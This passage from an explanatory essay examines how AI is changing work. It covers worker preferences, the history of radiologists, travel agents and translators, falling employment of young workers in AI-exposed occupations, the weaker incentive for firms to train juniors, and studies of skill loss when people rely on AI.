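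Cawley also reports Anthropic's finding that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. Workers then have a reason to change how much they use AI, or how much they say they use it, even if it is no more or less useful to them. In Almog's experiment, remote workers relied on AI less when their evaluator could see their AI use. Managers who push for more AI use could have the opposite effect and inflate usage figures.

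Anthropic has a commercial interest in all of these results because it sells the product, and it also employs the economists and chose which companies to interview. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that the company gains users and investors by portraying its technology as revolutionary. It may also want to reassure the public that people still have a role. These interests conflict, so they don't show which way the findings might be biased. The choice of companies is a clearer problem, because interviews with current customers leave out firms that tried Claude and gave up, which might have kept far more work with people.

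### What workers want to keep

Surveys of what workers want from AI give different results from surveys of what they use it for. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers welcomed automation for 46 percent of the tasks, mostly to free time for work they considered more valuable.

The study also introduced the Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a person takes part in a task. At level 1, AI does everything on its own. At level 2, it needs a little human input, and at level 3, the person and AI are equal partners. At level 4, AI can't finish the task without a person's input, and at level 5, a person has to be involved throughout. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred level 3. On nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

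Workers who chose level 3 wanted an equal partnership, which the scale defines as one that does better than either the worker or AI alone. The experiments show that pairing people with AI does not reliably produce this gain. A worker may want to be a partner on a task that AI does better alone, and the employer then has to decide whether the worker's satisfaction is worth the loss in quality.

AI can do some of the tasks that people want to keep. Ranjit and co-authors (2026) find that tasks which give workers a sense of agency or happiness may be more exposed to AI than others. Anthropic's engineers said that 44 percent of their work with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed, and that they would have enjoyed or didn't mind the rest. One engineer said they were less inclined to use Claude when a task excited them. People who keep tasks because they enjoy them might continue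 to do so even as models improve.

### Failure, rule, habit or choice

Low use of AI is weak evidence that a task needs a person. For about 40 percent of the activities in the national survey, between a fifth and a half of workers used AI. If AI can help some people with an activity, its limits can't fully explain why others in the same kind of work don't use it. Those others may be doing a harder version, though, since preparing a report for a court and preparing one for a sales meeting can count as the same activity.

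Whether someone uses AI for a task depends more on the individual worker than on the task. Some people use AI for much of what they do and others for almost nothing. The task alone explains 11 percent of the variation in AI use. Adding workers' age, sex, race and education raises this only to 13 percent, but accounting for each individual worker raises it to 44 percent.

Bick and colleagues suggest that habit and experience explain part of this. People who had been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more activities than newer users in similar jobs, out of the 4.7 that workers do on average. The researchers also looked at people whose other activities are ones where AI use is common, and estimate that a rise of 10 percentage points in AI use on a worker's other activities raises use on a given activity by 5 to 7 points. This estimate assumes that keener users don't choose jobs with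 more AI-friendly activities, and the researchers could rule that out only between broad groups of occupations.

If lack of experience is the main barrier, use will spread even if AI stops improving. But employers' rules could produce much of the same pattern. If a hospital bans chatbots, its secretaries can't use AI for letters, schedules or records, and their survey answers look the same as those of secretaries who dislike AI. Training would help the secretaries who dislike AI, but those under a ban need the hospital to change its rules.

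A worker's preference for a task protects it from automation only if the worker decides when to use AI. Anthropic's engineers could save the most interesting problems for themselves because they decided when to use Claude. Where managers decide what to automate, a worker may have to give up a favourite task and keep an unpopular one because AI still does it badly.

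## Whether the remaining human work grows, and who learns to do it

When machines take over part of a job, the rest of the work may become more valuable, or employers may need fewer people to do it. The consultant's total hours fell unless lower prices brought in enough new clients. Radiologists, travel agents and translators each lost an important task to machines years ago, with very different results.

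### Radiologists, travel agents and translators

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five or perhaps ten years. AI has since taken over or sped up parts of the work, such as spotting possible tumours, measuring organs and drafting reports. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared. But the US is short of radiologists, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

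Radiologists' average income has also risen, reaching $520,000 in 2025, 48 percent more than in 2015, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). Consumer prices rose by about 36 percent over those years, so the real increase was about 9 percent. US hospitals also offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025.

Hinton was more wrong about jobs than about technology, since an AI system from 2019 read chest X-rays more accurately than most of the 227 radiologists in the experiment. Radiologists kept the work of checking findings against the patient's history, deciding what is urgent, explaining results and signing reports. But their success is weak evidence that AI raises demand for the people who work with it, because an ageing population needs more scans whether or not AI makes them cheaper to read. If the number of scans had stayed the same, faster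 reading might have put some radiologists out of work.

Booking websites took over much of what travel agents did, including searching for flights, comparing hotel prices and issuing tickets. Agents still plan complicated trips, and many now charge fees for it. People kept travelling, but most no longer needed an agent. Garicano reports that travel agent employment is more than 60 percent below its peak around 2000, while average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. He concludes that the remaining agents earn more because software took over the less valuable part of their job.

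The averages can't show this, because the agents who left may have been the lowest paid. Suppose that in 2000, 40 of every 100 agents earned 99 percent of the private-sector average and the other 60 earned 79 percent, for a combined average of 87 percent. If the 60 then left, the average would rise to 99 percent although nobody's relative pay had changed. Researchers would have to follow the same agents over time to find out how much those who stayed gained. Even if the whole rise was a real gain for them, the occupation's total earnings, relative to average private pay, fell by more than half.

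Translators increasingly correct a machine's first draft instead of writing their own, and they keep more of the work where a mistake is expensive or style matters, as in contracts and novels. *Lost in Translation* (Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared US local labour markets and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. It estimates that the country had about 28,000 fewer translator jobs by 2023 than it would otherwise have had. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36 percent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, though those who had lost work may have been more likely to respond.

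Cheap machine translation increased demand, and people now translate web pages and messages they would never have paid a translator for. But they use the machine's version as it is, so the extra demand brings translators little work. A hospital can't use a machine's list of possible tumours as it is, because somebody has to decide what it means for the patient. The productivity effect therefore helps workers only if customers still need the human part of the product. Whether they will need it is easier to judge in advance than how much demand will grow.

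### Employment by age

The changes in these histories took decades, and most of the technology was much weaker than today's AI. The most detailed US evidence for the period since ChatGPT's release comes from ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms until June 2026. They ranked occupations by the 2023 exposure scores and split them into five groups.

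The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the group of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4 percent from November 2022, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. According to SIEPR, employment of older software developers and customer service representatives held steady or grew while the number of young ones fell.

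The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks a similar sample of 25,000 firms. It reports that employment of young workers has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year in occupations exposed to AI and grown by 2 percent a year in the least exposed.

The 19 percent compares exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so it is not an estimate of how many jobs AI has removed. A young person who can't get an exposed job and takes a less exposed one widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other. Total employment of this age group fell by only about 2 percent. If everyone who missed out on an exposed job had found a less exposed one, and both groups would otherwise have shrunk by the same 2 percent, the exposed occupations would be short of about 9 percent of their young workers instead of 19.

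The gap comes from hiring rates, which firms have cut more for young workers in exposed jobs than for other young workers. The rate at which young workers in exposed jobs leave or are laid off has fallen. Base pay has hardly changed, although the theory that expertise decides who keeps the work predicts that it would. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that pay may adjust slowly, or that AI may be removing both expert and simple tasks, with effects on pay that cancel out. Their data also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs.

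Whether AI is used to automate work or augment it seems to matter for employment. Using Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of the youngest workers grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations whose automation score was one standard deviation higher. Higher augmentation scores had no clear association with employment growth for these workers, but were associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. This fits the idea that AI replaces junior workers and helps senior ones. However, the findings are less reliable because the records often assign conversations to the wrong occupation.

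### Rival explanations

Critics proposed other causes as soon as the first version appeared in 2025. Google economists pointed to interest rates, while others blamed overhiring by technology companies, remote work and the pandemic (Fortune, 2026). Interest rates are a serious candidate because they began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring.

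Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows how far employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell behind in the most exposed group compared with the least exposed.

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
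| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, judging by how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020. The gap has also kept widening since rates peaked. Leaving out technology firms or computing occupations makes little difference.

Education matters much more. Holding it constant halves the gap, and the gap that remains after all three controls could be due to chance. If graduates are doing badly for some unrelated reason, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, the smaller gap is the better estimate of AI's effect. If AI is replacing the textbook knowledge that graduates bring, holding education constant removes part of AI's effect. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, partly because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35 percent graduates.

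Exposed occupations also did unusually well early in the pandemic. Compared with the least exposed group, their employment of young workers rose by about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, but the other 17 came after late 2022, by which time a return to normal should have ended.

A bigger doubt is whether the ADP firms are typical. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the difference between the two sources is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and comes partly from revisions to the survey's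 weights. They call all their results descriptive, not estimates of what AI caused.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises two studies that compare firms by their use of AI, and their results conflict. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was no stronger in firms that encouraged staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained the decline in junior hiring, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result in their payroll data.

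Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, found no systematic increase in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations. In Angelo (2026), *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, they say their method would clearly detect a doubling of unemployment from 3 to 6 percent. It might miss smaller increases. They also found that young workers were about 14 percent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though this result is barely statistically significant.

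Official figures count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, but TechInformed notes that young people who aren't hired may stay in an old job, take a different one or go back to school. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, partly checked for this by also counting graduates who want a job but aren't looking. The unemployment rate is nearly two points higher with them included, but neither measure rose significantly in summer 2026. Young graduates seem to be missing out on certain jobs more than on work altogether. That could still hurt them if they would have learned a profession in those jobs.

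### Why firms hire fewer juniors

Since early 2025, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27 to 9 percent, and the junior share of its technical staff from 21 to 14 percent, according to figures the company published and Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes. In an April 2026 survey reported by 华尔街见闻, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

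These percentages are shares of a company that roughly tripled in size in a year. If technical hiring also tripled, 9 percent of the new total is the same number of people as 27 percent of the old one. If the technical staff grew from 100 to 300, for example, the number of juniors would have doubled from 21 to 42. The figures show that Anthropic's growth went mostly to experienced people, but not that the company cut the number of juniors.

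In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments but can now use Claude, so the company pays for "senior intuition". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) notes that outside researchers questioned the framing of Anthropic's report and the motives behind it, since the company was expected to go public soon.

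In a German experiment, *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) tested what makes managers willing to replace junior staff with AI. They asked managers at 1,435 firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in work that entry-level staff usually do. Half read that the work was standardised, such as maintaining data or answering routine enquiries. The others read that it needed professional judgement and knowledge of the context, such as writing individual recommendations. All then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring someone, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

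Managers' readiness to replace a hire averaged 3.2 for standardised work and about 0.5 less for complex work, so the type of task matters as well as the worker's lack of experience. Managers wanted a person to check AI's output in both cases, rating this at 4.3 for standardised work and only 0.15 higher for complex work. Those whose firms used more kinds of AI were readier to replace a hire, by about 0.26 points for each kind. Two more kinds of AI therefore went with about as large a difference as the one between standardised and complex work. If familiarity with AI causes this, complex tasks will protect juniors less as AI spreads.

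Before reading the scenario, the managers had said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years:

| | Less hiring | No effect | More hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level staff | 31.3% | 63% | 5.5% |
| Experienced staff | 24.9% | 65% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany predicted that managers would expect to increase hiring of experienced workers, but more managers expected to reduce it than to increase it. These results reflect intentions and overrepresent large firms, but they count against the idea that demand will shift from junior to senior workers. Experience may protect workers from AI without increasing the demand for them.

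### The training problem

Juniors learn by doing simple work. An analyst who has reconciled hundreds of accounts notices when a figure looks wrong, and an associate who has read many contracts knows which clauses cause trouble. Employers could afford to teach juniors because the simple work was useful in itself. If AI does that work, employers lose their reason to pay for the practice, even if they still need experienced people.

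Suppose a junior costs $60,000 a year and does routine work that would otherwise cost the firm $50,000. Three years of training then costs the firm a net $30,000. If AI can do the routine work for $5,000 a year, the same training costs $165,000. After training, the employee might be worth $20,000 a year more than the firm pays them. At that rate, the time the firm needs to recover its training costs rises from a year and a half to more than eight years, and many people leave before then.

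Each firm therefore does better by hiring people trained elsewhere, but if all firms do this, they eventually run out of trained people to hire. A shortage would raise the pay of experienced staff, which should make juniors willing to accept lower wages in return for training. There is little sign of this yet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious link between AI exposure and the starting pay of young workers.

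A shortage of experienced people is hard to correct because it appears years after firms stop training them. If it takes eight years to train a good manager or engineer, firms that cut junior hiring in 2026 will notice the shortage in 2034. By then AI may be able to do the senior work too, in which case the firms will have lost little by not training anyone. Cutting junior hiring is therefore a reasonable bet for those who think human-led work is a passing stage. But if AI's judgement improves more slowly than its ability to do routine work, firms will still need experienced people, and the shortage will be expensive.

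Some employers are redesigning junior jobs instead. IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said in February 2026 that the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, with junior developers doing less routine coding and spending more time with customers. Others ask juniors for skills that used to come later in a career. Rost and Stephany cite a study by Westby and co-authors, which found that employers still advertising junior software jobs ask for more experience, problem-solving and communication. This helps the firm, but it is unclear where applicants would get the experience.

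### How using AI affects skill

People who already have a skill may lose some of it when they use AI. Budzyń and co-authors (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. Before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found one in 22.4 percent.

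The drop of 6 percentage points is large enough to matter for patients and unlikely to be chance, but AI may not have caused it. The study compared the three months before AI arrived with the three months after, and had no group of doctors who never used it. The doctors also did far more examinations in the second period, 1,382 in total compared with 795, so they may have been rushed or tired. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within months how to spot an adenoma. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marker and looked less carefully without it. If so, regular practice without AI might restore their performance. The finding is also weak evidence about trainees, who may never learn to look carefully.

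*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers used an unfamiliar software library. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who worked without one. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. Participants who used the assistant mainly to ask for explanations did much better than those who had it write the code, though they may have been more interested in learning to begin with.

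AI doesn't always have this effect. The customer-support workers who stayed faster when their assistant broke down seem to have learned from its suggestions. The less educated Argentine participants did slightly better afterwards than similar people who had never had AI. In both cases, people saw good examples of work they found difficult. Whether people learn from such examples probably depends on how much thinking they still have to do.

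Designers can make AI leave more of the thinking to the learner. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and co-authors (2025) had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of the answer, or with neither.

| | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score without AI, compared with no AI |
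|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gives hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The tutor avoided the harm, but its users learned no more than students without AI, although they had done far better during practice. An employer who judged trainees by the work they produced with AI would badly overestimate what either group of AI users had learned. Teachers could write the tutor's hints in advance because school mathematics has known answers, but it is harder to prepare hints for a delicate client meeting.

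Firms could also train juniors by having them review AI's drafts. Juniors would see far more cases than they could work through themselves, but they can learn from a mistake only if they notice it or someone points it out. They will also see fewer mistakes as AI improves. Someone who reviews 20 drafts a week would see about four serious errors a week if AI made one in 20 percent of drafts, but only about ten a year if it made one in 1 percent. The firm could add errors on purpose and tell juniors which ones they missed, or have juniors write their own version before they see the AI's. Both take time that produces nothing the firm can sell, so the firm again has to pay for training that routine work used to cover.
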